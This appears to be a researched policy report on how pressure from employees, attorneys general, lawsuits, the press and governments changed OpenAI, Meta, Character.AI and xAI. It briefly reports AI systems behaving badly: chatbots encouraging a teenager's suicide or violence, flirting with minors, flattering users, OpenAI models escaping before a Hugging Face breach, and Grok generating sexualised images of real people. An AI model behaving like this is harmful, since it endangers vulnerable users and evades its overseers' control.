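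In January 2026 OpenAI expanded its Raising Concerns Policy from 3 pages to 13. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, found that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before receiving them. California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies, is a likelier cause, because it took effect that month and OpenAI cites it in the policy. The Information reports that OpenAI had lobbied against laws with such protections, which makes it less likely that the company would have expanded the policy as much without one.

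There is no public sign that OpenAI has brought back the old exit terms. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to hear their objections to the company's restructuring, according to Fortune (2025). Under the old terms, they might have risked their shares by doing so.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised its work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and study AI models. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* on 21 May 2024 that the team never received close to that amount. Six sources told him that the team's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed each quarter, was far smaller, and that executives routinely refused requests for more. The team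 published one notable paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had until July 2027 to provide most of the compute. But it disbanded the team of about 25 after less than a year and moved its members to other work, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to provide most of the compute later.

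In a 2026 New Yorker article quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. One researcher said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

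The November revolt may have worsened the compute shortage. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of the sources said the problems grew after November, while another said the team had lacked compute from the beginning. If the five are right, the staff letter indirectly harmed OpenAI's safety research.

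The five senators who wrote in July asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research (Senator Schatz's office 2024). OpenAI answered that it would continue to uphold the promise, but described it as 20% for "safety-related research over multiple years", according to NDTV. The next day Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company" (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*). He introduced this with "as we said last july", but the original announcement was about controlling superintelligent AI, and the new wording could also cover routine work on making current products safe.

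OpenAI kept the number but changed what it was for. Researchers continued to leave, and Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had gone by August 2024. OpenAI still did not restore the team or the compute it had been promised.

### Why OpenAI gave way on the exit terms but not on compute

Vox's first report on OpenAI's exit terms and Fortune's first report on the team's compute were published four days apart. Both relied on insiders, and OpenAI was already facing heavy criticism. Press attention alone therefore can't explain why the company dropped the exit terms within a week but never restored the team's compute.

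Better documents are part of the explanation. Vox could publish contracts signed by executives, whereas Kahn had anonymous sources and a promise that nobody had defined. But Altman apologised four days before Vox published the documents, so the documents may explain why OpenAI later released former staff from their agreements, but not why it began to back down.

OpenAI also faced more legal risk over the exit terms than over its public promise to fund research. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and a former employee could have challenged the threat in court. It is much less obvious who could have sued over the research promise. Still, the SEC complaint came after the May release, and no public record shows that legal advice drove the decision.

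Giving up the threat to take shares was far cheaper for OpenAI than providing the promised compute. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, so this cost it no money, though it lost some protection from criticism. According to the New Yorker, the compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, and OpenAI could use the same chips to build and run its products.

The exit terms also mattered to far more employees than the compute shortage did. OpenAI's staff often received most of their pay in shares, so the terms mattered to anyone who might leave one day and to recruits comparing job offers. The compute shortage directly affected only about 25 people, and other teams could use the chips they didn't get. The promise of compute had once helped OpenAI keep its safety researchers (Leike called it "a pretty effective retention tool"), but it was much less useful for that after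 he and Sutskever left.

Cost and the interests of the wider staff seem to be the best explanations. The June change to the share-sale rules fits both, because it cost OpenAI little and was valuable to hundreds of people. But the exit terms differed from the compute promise in all four respects, so the comparison can't show how much each mattered.

Employees sometimes changed OpenAI's plans without having a financial interest in the outcome. The New Yorker also describes an earlier fundraising idea, the "countries plan", under which OpenAI would have played governments against one another. Executives abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting, although Brockman says he was never serious about it. Page Hedley, then an OpenAI employee, thought the risk of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of war between great powers. But OpenAI only had to drop an idea, whereas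 keeping the 20% promise would have required chips it wanted for other work.

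## State attorneys general and OpenAI's corporate restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could threaten to stop OpenAI from changing its legal form, which it badly wanted to do, just as its employees could threaten to leave. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a restructuring plan that would end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan five months later, and in October 2025 it accepted twenty conditions so that the attorneys general would not object to the rest.

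### Why two states had a say

OpenAI began as a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities. For OpenAI, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The charity's mission is to ensure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority over OpenAI because he supervises any charity that does business or holds assets in the state, wherever it is incorporated.

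OpenAI needed both officials to cooperate because its investors wanted a new structure. Since 2019 the nonprofit had controlled a for-profit arm with capped returns. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in the company's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had declined to invest because of this structure. The investments OpenAI did secure depended on changing it soon. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, reported that OpenAI might have had to repay $26.6 billion. It also reported that SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, had just approved its remaining $22.5 billion when the restructuring went through. A lawsuit by either attorney general could therefore have done OpenAI a lot of damage by delaying the restructuring, even if the state eventually lost.

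### From the December plan to the May reversal

Under the December plan, the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would keep some shares, reportedly worth about $30 billion, and spend its money in areas such as health care, education and science. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the plan, the nonprofit would have no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder.

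Both officials were already investigating. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan leaked, and hired independent lawyers and financial advisers. Bonta said in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which puts the start in about spring 2024.

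The best-known public appeals came later, in April 2025. On 9 April, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to block the restructuring, have the charity's assets properly valued and give them to independent charities. The open letter "Not For Private Gain" followed two weeks later, with more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees (Goldman, 2025). It asked both attorneys general to demand answers from the company and, according to Lawfare, to make sure that the nonprofit kept control.

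On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the company. Altman told employees in a letter that the decision came "after hearing from civic leaders and having discussions" with the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI would still remove its caps on profit. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told reporters that the same people would probably sit on the nonprofit and for-profit boards at first (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025).

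The campaigners wrote to the attorneys general again a week later. Semafor's *OpenAI’s for-profit plan switch isn’t enough, opponents say* (2025) reports that they wanted more safeguards and doubted that the nonprofit would fully control the new company. OpenAI's lawyers could now tell Bonta that the April petitioners were asking him to stop a restructuring that OpenAI was no longer planning.

### What OpenAI conceded in October 2025

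California set out its terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. Delaware issued a statement of no objection with nearly the same conditions. Four of them matter most for safety:

- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
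- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It holds this power through special shares called Class N.
- The attorneys general get advance notice of major changes in governance. California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. OpenAI's senior executives must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.

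OpenAI also agreed to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission and to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the new structure with the old one and the original plan.

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
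| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Safety and security decisions, and who the directors are |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, according to press reports | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus more shares if the company's value grows tenfold within 15 years |

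OpenAI's board had already defined the safety committee's powers in September 2024, in a document it has never published. The attorneys general kept these powers with the nonprofit and made preserving them an obligation to the state.

### Who can enforce the terms

The attorneys general can enforce the commitments OpenAI made in its restructuring. Disputes over the California memorandum go to San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Both attorneys general can also act under charity law, because the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to its mission. Not For Private Gain argues that a state could intervene if, for example, the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

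The nonprofit can also act for itself, because it can dismiss the company's directors and because the company had to sign a contract giving the safety committee a right of approval over safety and security decisions. The memorandum gives members of the public no such rights, even though they are supposed to be the charity's beneficiaries.

Some of the terms would be hard to enforce. The memorandum entitles Bonta to notice of a major change but gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop the change. It sets no fines. Directors must consider only the mission, but a state would need good records of their discussions to prove that profit had influenced them.

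The company also had to adopt the OpenAI Charter, which contains a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise is not legally binding on the company, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

### What made OpenAI change its plan

There is strong evidence that the attorneys general caused the October agreements. Bonta agreed not to object "in reliance on" the promises in the memorandum, so the document connects the pressure with the concessions. A comparison with Anthropic also supports this explanation. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) notes that Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But no charity controls Anthropic, so state charity regulators never had the same leverage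 over it.

The evidence that the attorneys general caused the May reversal is moderate. OpenAI credited its talks with the two offices, and Delaware says the change came after "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general. Both sides had reasons to say this, since OpenAI still needed the officials' goodwill and elected officials like to take credit. OpenAI may also have already partly wanted what it conceded. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. Elon Musk had just offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit.

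Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was also suing the company, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. Altman told reporters that the lawsuit had nothing to do with the reversal, but Fortune (2025) plainly did not believe him. The timing suggests a connection, because a federal judge had sent some of Musk's claims to trial the week before. According to Obsolete, she had also made clear that she could block the restructuring if Musk had the legal right to sue over it.

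The evidence that Musk's lawsuit caused the reversal is weak. OpenAI completed the restructuring while the lawsuit was still pending, and its investors went ahead too. Bonta's office had refused Musk permission to sue on the state's behalf. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), though OpenAI could not have counted on that a year earlier.

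Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring as well. It consented in October in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion. This helps explain the financial side of the deal, but there is no sign that Microsoft asked for the nonprofit to keep control. Investors' demands explain why OpenAI restructured and why it removed the profit caps, but they don't explain the safety terms.

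Keeping the nonprofit in control may also have been a fairly small concession for OpenAI, as its concession on exit agreements had been a year earlier. Altman said that a "fully normal company" might find it easier to raise money, but the new plan was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed.

### How campaigners may have worked through the officials

The campaigners could offer two elected officials legal arguments, testimony from former employees and some public support for a fight with a powerful company, but they had no power to block the restructuring themselves.

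OpenAI appeared to take this outside pressure seriously. Its lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page response to the April petition. It had also set up a commission of civic leaders, including the farm workers' organiser Dolores Huerta, to advise on its charitable work, and the commission's request for ideas went to all the petitioners. The May reversal granted the central demand of "Not For Private Gain" within twelve days, and the October terms met many of the objections in the group's second letter. Catherine Bracy, one of the campaigners, takes credit in the title of *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026).

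Still, the evidence for the campaigners' influence is only moderate. Both investigations began before their best-known letters, and Jennings's announcement does not mention them. When OpenAI thanked "civic leaders", it may have meant its own commission. The letters probably did more to shape what the officials asked for than to get them interested. The campaigners also failed to save the profit caps or get the restructuring blocked.

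The attorneys general had some priorities of their own. The first promise in the California memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state. Obsolete notes that, according to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI executives had discussed leaving if they didn't get their way, although Altman says he told Bonta that the company would not make that threat. Legal experts had told Obsolete that OpenAI should have had to prove the restructuring would advance its mission. Jennings and Bonta could have insisted on that in court but chose to negotiate.

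### The critics' case

Critics' main complaint is that the nonprofit's directors are mostly supervising themselves. When the restructuring took effect, all of them also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped to organise the campaign, told Obsolete that this overlap badly undermined the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the outcome was better than he had expected, because directors on both boards still owe a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce. Markov is right about the law, but to enforce that duty a state would have to show that a director with two legitimate roles had acted in the wrong one.

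The company's board also decides which of its directors count as independent. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, all had personal stakes in Cerebras.

The nonprofit also controls less than it used to. The mission no longer has priority in decisions outside safety and security, such as lobbying. Other shareholders can now remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. The nonprofit gets extra shares if OpenAI's value grows tenfold, which could tempt its safety committee to favour speed.

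Altman defended removing the profit caps by saying they made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Obsolete replied with what seems the better argument, that the caps would have mattered only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, so investors had little reason to fight them unless they thought that might happen.

The strongest defence of the new structure is that the old one was weaker than it looked. The nonprofit's board used its full powers to remove Altman in 2023, and he was back within days. Even *Not For Private Gain* accepts that the states may now watch OpenAI more closely in practice, because they have specific terms to check and regular meetings where they can ask about them.

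### Compliance in the first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed twenty of OpenAI's commitments. It rated the company compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on another eight, for which little evidence was public. It rated three "potentially noncompliant": the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, unclear or not yet due.

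The most encouraging evidence came from the trial in Musk's failed lawsuit. Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. It isn't clear when the delays happened, so some may have come before the agreements.

The review found no sign that the nonprofit had a chief executive or any staff to help it oversee the company. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The attorneys general had described the arrangement differently. The review also could not determine whether the safety committee had heard about earlier escapes by OpenAI's models before the breach of Hugging Face in July.

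They also found that in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate, weaker framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The new framework leaves out the older one's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical threshold.

OpenAI soon dealt with one of the review's complaints. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card* called this the "bare minimum", since nine of the eleven directors still sat on both boards. OpenAI probably created the position because of the agreements, and it may have chosen a safety researcher because of the uproar over Hugging Face.

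Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI that month and served a subpoena on 30 September, Xinhua reports. His lawsuit over the breach, filed in November, names the nonprofit as well as the company, but the laws cited on its first page are not charity laws. His office alleges in the suit that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the office. Under the memorandum, Bonta was supposed to receive "timely information" about OpenAI's operations through regular meetings. If his account is right, after a year of that arrangement he still lacked information he needed about the company's safety failures.

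## Lawsuits, investigations and chatbot rules for minors

While California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, lawsuits and press reports were pushing OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI to change how their chatbots treated minors. The cause is clearest at Meta, which deleted some of its rules after a reporter asked about them. Several pressures overlapped at Character.AI and OpenAI, and OpenAI said it was already building its new controls when the parents of a dead teenager sued.

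### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them created by other users. In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of these characters, sued the company. The same day, the company announced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Such measures take more than a day to build, so the lawsuit may explain when the company announced them but probably not why it started work on them.

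Two Texas families then alleged that a chatbot had told a teenager that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. The company added parental controls in December 2024, as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes. But in October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child.

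On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company also promised a new age-checking system. The ban affected about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

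Character.AI attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", as quoted by K-12 Dive. There is no public sign that the company had planned the ban before the pressure began. The evidence that outside pressure caused the ban is moderate, and no inside account shows which pressure mattered most.

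### OpenAI's parental controls and age prediction

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. That day OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which promised parental controls "soon". OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but "recent heartbreaking cases" persuaded it to do so earlier. It also admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its rules.

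A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said the company had begun building the controls "earlier this year" and would launch them within a month. The Independent took this to imply that the controls were not a response to Adam's death. OpenAI published no evidence of when the work began, but it launched the controls 27 days later, which suggests that some of the work was already done.

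OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes controls that take effect when a parent and a teenager link their accounts. ChatGPT then reduces graphic content and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay for the teenager. Parents can also set quiet hours or turn off features such as voice and memory. If software detects signs of possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and, if they find acute distress, alert the parents.

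OpenAI announced a second measure on 16 September, the day Adam's father testified to a Senate subcommittee. The company would estimate which users were under 18 and give them a restricted version of ChatGPT, even if nobody had linked their account to a parent's. It started using the system on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate is based on the age a user gives, how old the account is, and when and how the person uses ChatGPT. If the estimate is uncertain, the system treats the user as a minor. Adults wrongly treated as minors can prove their age with a selfie.

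There is moderate evidence that the lawsuit sped up the parental controls. The evidence that it sped up age prediction is weaker, because OpenAI also had a commercial reason to separate adults from children. OpenAI had already mentioned letting adults "unlock adult capabilities" in its September announcement, and *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ARY News, linked the launch to the company's plan to allow adult content.

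### Meta's internal rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that a 200-page Meta document on chatbot behaviour allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children (*Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with children*, 2025). Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed passages after receiving questions from Reuters earlier that month, so the first change came before the article. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the article appeared.

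Meta announced broader changes on 29 August. Its chatbots would stop discussing self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and romance with teenagers, and would direct them to professional help instead. Teenagers would also lose access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". According to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025), spokesperson Stephanie Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called these "interim changes", with more permanent ones in preparation. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to all its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.

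The evidence that Reuters caused the August changes is strong. Meta said it removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and its admission about the old guidelines was embarrassing. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation may have hastened the second round of changes, but *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), from his office, shows that he was reacting to the same report.

### How long the changes took

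| Change | Trigger | Announcement | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Setzer lawsuit, October 2024 | 29 October 2025, about a year later | By 25 November 2025, 27 days later |
| OpenAI adds parental controls | Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Same day, with a timetable 7 days later | 29 September 2025, 34 days after the first promise |
| OpenAI predicts users' ages | Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | 16 September 2025, 21 days later | 20 January 2026, 126 days later |
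| Meta removes passages from its rules | Reuters' questions, early August 2025 | Reported on 14 August, less than two weeks later | Already done |
| Meta restricts chats with teenagers | Reuters' article, 14 August 2025 | 29 August 2025, 15 days later | Reported as immediate |

These gaps partly reflect how disruptive each change was. Meta could quickly delete a few passages, whereas Character.AI had to bar a tenth of its users from its main product.

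### What each kind of pressure contributed

Press reports produced the fastest changes, including the removal of several Character.AI chatbots that journalists had identified. They also gave officials something to investigate.

Private lawsuits seem to have affected OpenAI's timetable more than its plans. They were a lasting financial threat to Character.AI. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several lawsuits brought by families.

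On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. By then Meta had changed its rules and OpenAI had promised parental controls. Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat 48 days after the orders. The inquiry may well have contributed, since the company mentioned regulators. But Meta and OpenAI received the same orders and did not impose such a ban that autumn, so the inquiry alone can't explain Character.AI's decision. Character.AI was also smaller, and companionship was its main product.

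On 25 August, four days before Meta's second round of changes, 44 attorneys general also wrote to Meta, OpenAI and other companies to warn them about harm to children. The California and Delaware attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about teenagers' safety on 5 September, three days after it had given a timetable for parental controls. Their letter can't have caused that promise, but it may have influenced the details. OpenAI later named both among the officials who had informed its approach. It had good reason to listen to them, because they were still deciding whether to oppose its restructuring.

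On 13 October 2025, California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and vetoed a stricter bill. Among other things, SB 243 requires companies to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks, and to take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. ChatGPT already had break reminders. Sixteen days after the signing, Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chats for minors, which was more drastic than anything the law required. The company may have been trying to prevent stricter legislation, but the evidence for that is weak.

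### The return of GPT-4o

Users could push OpenAI in the other direction. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many people complained that they had lost a warmer model, and some described it as a friend. Within about a day, Altman said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

The evidence that users caused this reversal is strong, since OpenAI restored the model soon after withdrawing it and credited user feedback for the decision. OpenAI restored the model faster than it introduced any of the protections for minors, though restoring an existing model is much easier than building new software. Four months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a version of the same model because users complained that it flattered them too much.

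Restoring GPT-4o gave users back a model that was less safe in mental health emergencies. OpenAI said later that month that GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses in those situations by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. Adam Raine had also used GPT-4o, according to the lawsuit his parents filed less than three weeks after OpenAI restored the model.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It went ahead despite renewed protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI more eager to retire the model, but low use is enough to explain the decision.

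### Whether the protections work

There is little public evidence that any of these measures have made teenagers safer. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reports "encouraging engagement from families" with parental controls but gives no figure, and even a figure for engagement would show little about safety. OpenAI's announcement of age prediction gives no error rate. Since August 2026, the company has published tests of how its models answer difficult prompts on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders under its rules for teenagers. Those tests are useful, but they don't measure what happens to the people using the models.

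The parental controls work only if a teenager agrees to link accounts. Teenagers can also unlink the accounts, although ChatGPT tells the parent. OpenAI acknowledges that determined users can get around the safeguards. Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, cover families who never set up the controls. OpenAI automatically places users in ChatGPT for Teens if they say they are under 18 or the system judges that they are. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that, under updated rules, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

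Age checks also require users to give up some privacy. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) ranks teenagers' safety above privacy and freedom when they conflict. Some adults will have to submit a selfie to regain access to a product they already used.

Character.AI's ban drew different objections. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called it a "good first step" but told Fortune that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy in the process. She also argued that the features that make users emotionally dependent harm adults too. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some teenagers might harm themselves when they lost their chatbots, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The company phased in the ban over four weeks, but it's unclear how many teenagers still had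 trouble.

### The state lawsuits of 2026

These measures did not stop the lawsuits. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, all Republicans except Arizona's, sued in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence.

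OpenAI answered that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections," including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system could be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company."

So OpenAI was now using the protections it had introduced under pressure as part of its defence, which gives it a reason to keep them. But the states are suing under consumer protection laws, and they accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety as well as causing harm. If the safeguards work less well than OpenAI says, any claim it makes about them could become evidence against it.

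The lawsuits may also have encouraged OpenAI to launch ChatGPT for Teens, which came two months after Florida's suit and 42 states' demand for records. The evidence is weak, because OpenAI presented the product as the next step in work it had begun in 2025. The eight states sued too late to have influenced the launch.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after its ban took effect. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The quoted passage doesn't mention the loss of teenage users, which may also have hurt the company.

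The company then tried to sell its platform along with the private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Minors could still use other features, so their accounts don't show that the ban had failed, but Character.AI still held what they had told its chatbots. Some of those chatbots had posed as therapists. One had promised testers from two consumer groups that anything they shared would stay private, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

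The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was one day old when Character.AI selected it on 14 November. It offered $10 million, and the terms put no privacy limits on its use of the data. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that they asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. They also argued that the platform could not be sold without the safeguards that state companion-chatbot laws require. This may prove to be a more important use of those laws than any in 2025.

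Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, Character.AI said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. There is moderate evidence that the attorneys general caused this exclusion. They had asked for almost exactly this, and the initial terms had no such protection, but Character.AI did not say why it had changed the terms.

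Adults' chat histories will still go to the new owner, which has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, so the exclusion for minors was not yet final.

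## Countries that blocked Grok over sexualised images

xAI came under pressure in January 2026 because people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, and the images were spreading on X, Elon Musk's social network. Three countries blocked Grok, and Apple privately threatened to remove it from the App Store. This pressure was harsher than the lawsuits and press reports that had led companies to change their chatbots' rules for minors. X restricted the image feature twice in under a week, the first time before any country had blocked Grok.

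### How the images spread

Users on X needed only one public reply to a photo to have Grok put the woman in it in a bikini and post the edited picture in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that abusers had previously needed a separate tool, a copy of the photo and somewhere to post the result.

As early as May 2025, journalists reported that Grok was producing sexualised images, to little visible effect. In December xAI gave Grok new image-editing features, and by the end of the month many users were asking it to undress women. One analysis estimated that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour on 5 and 6 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it produced millions of sexualised images of real people within weeks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for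 the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Pressure | Response from X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report the images to prosecutors | X warns users not to make illegal content |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demands an explanation by 9 January | X replies by the deadline |
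| 9 January | Britain's prime minister says all options are on the table | X limits Grok's image replies to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, then Malaysia | No new restriction announced |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | No new restriction announced |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X says Grok will stop editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing |
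| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | xAI agrees to remove certain tools, and access returns on 21 January |
| 23 January | 35 US attorneys general demand an end to the deepfakes | Malaysia restores access after X reports extra safety measures |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | Indonesia restores access on 1 February |
| January, exact dates not public | Apple rejects updates and threatens to remove Grok | xAI submits revised versions |

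### What criticism and early warnings achieved

X at first blamed its users. Its safety account wrote that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*. Musk joked about a picture of a toaster in a bikini, and xAI answered journalists with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies".

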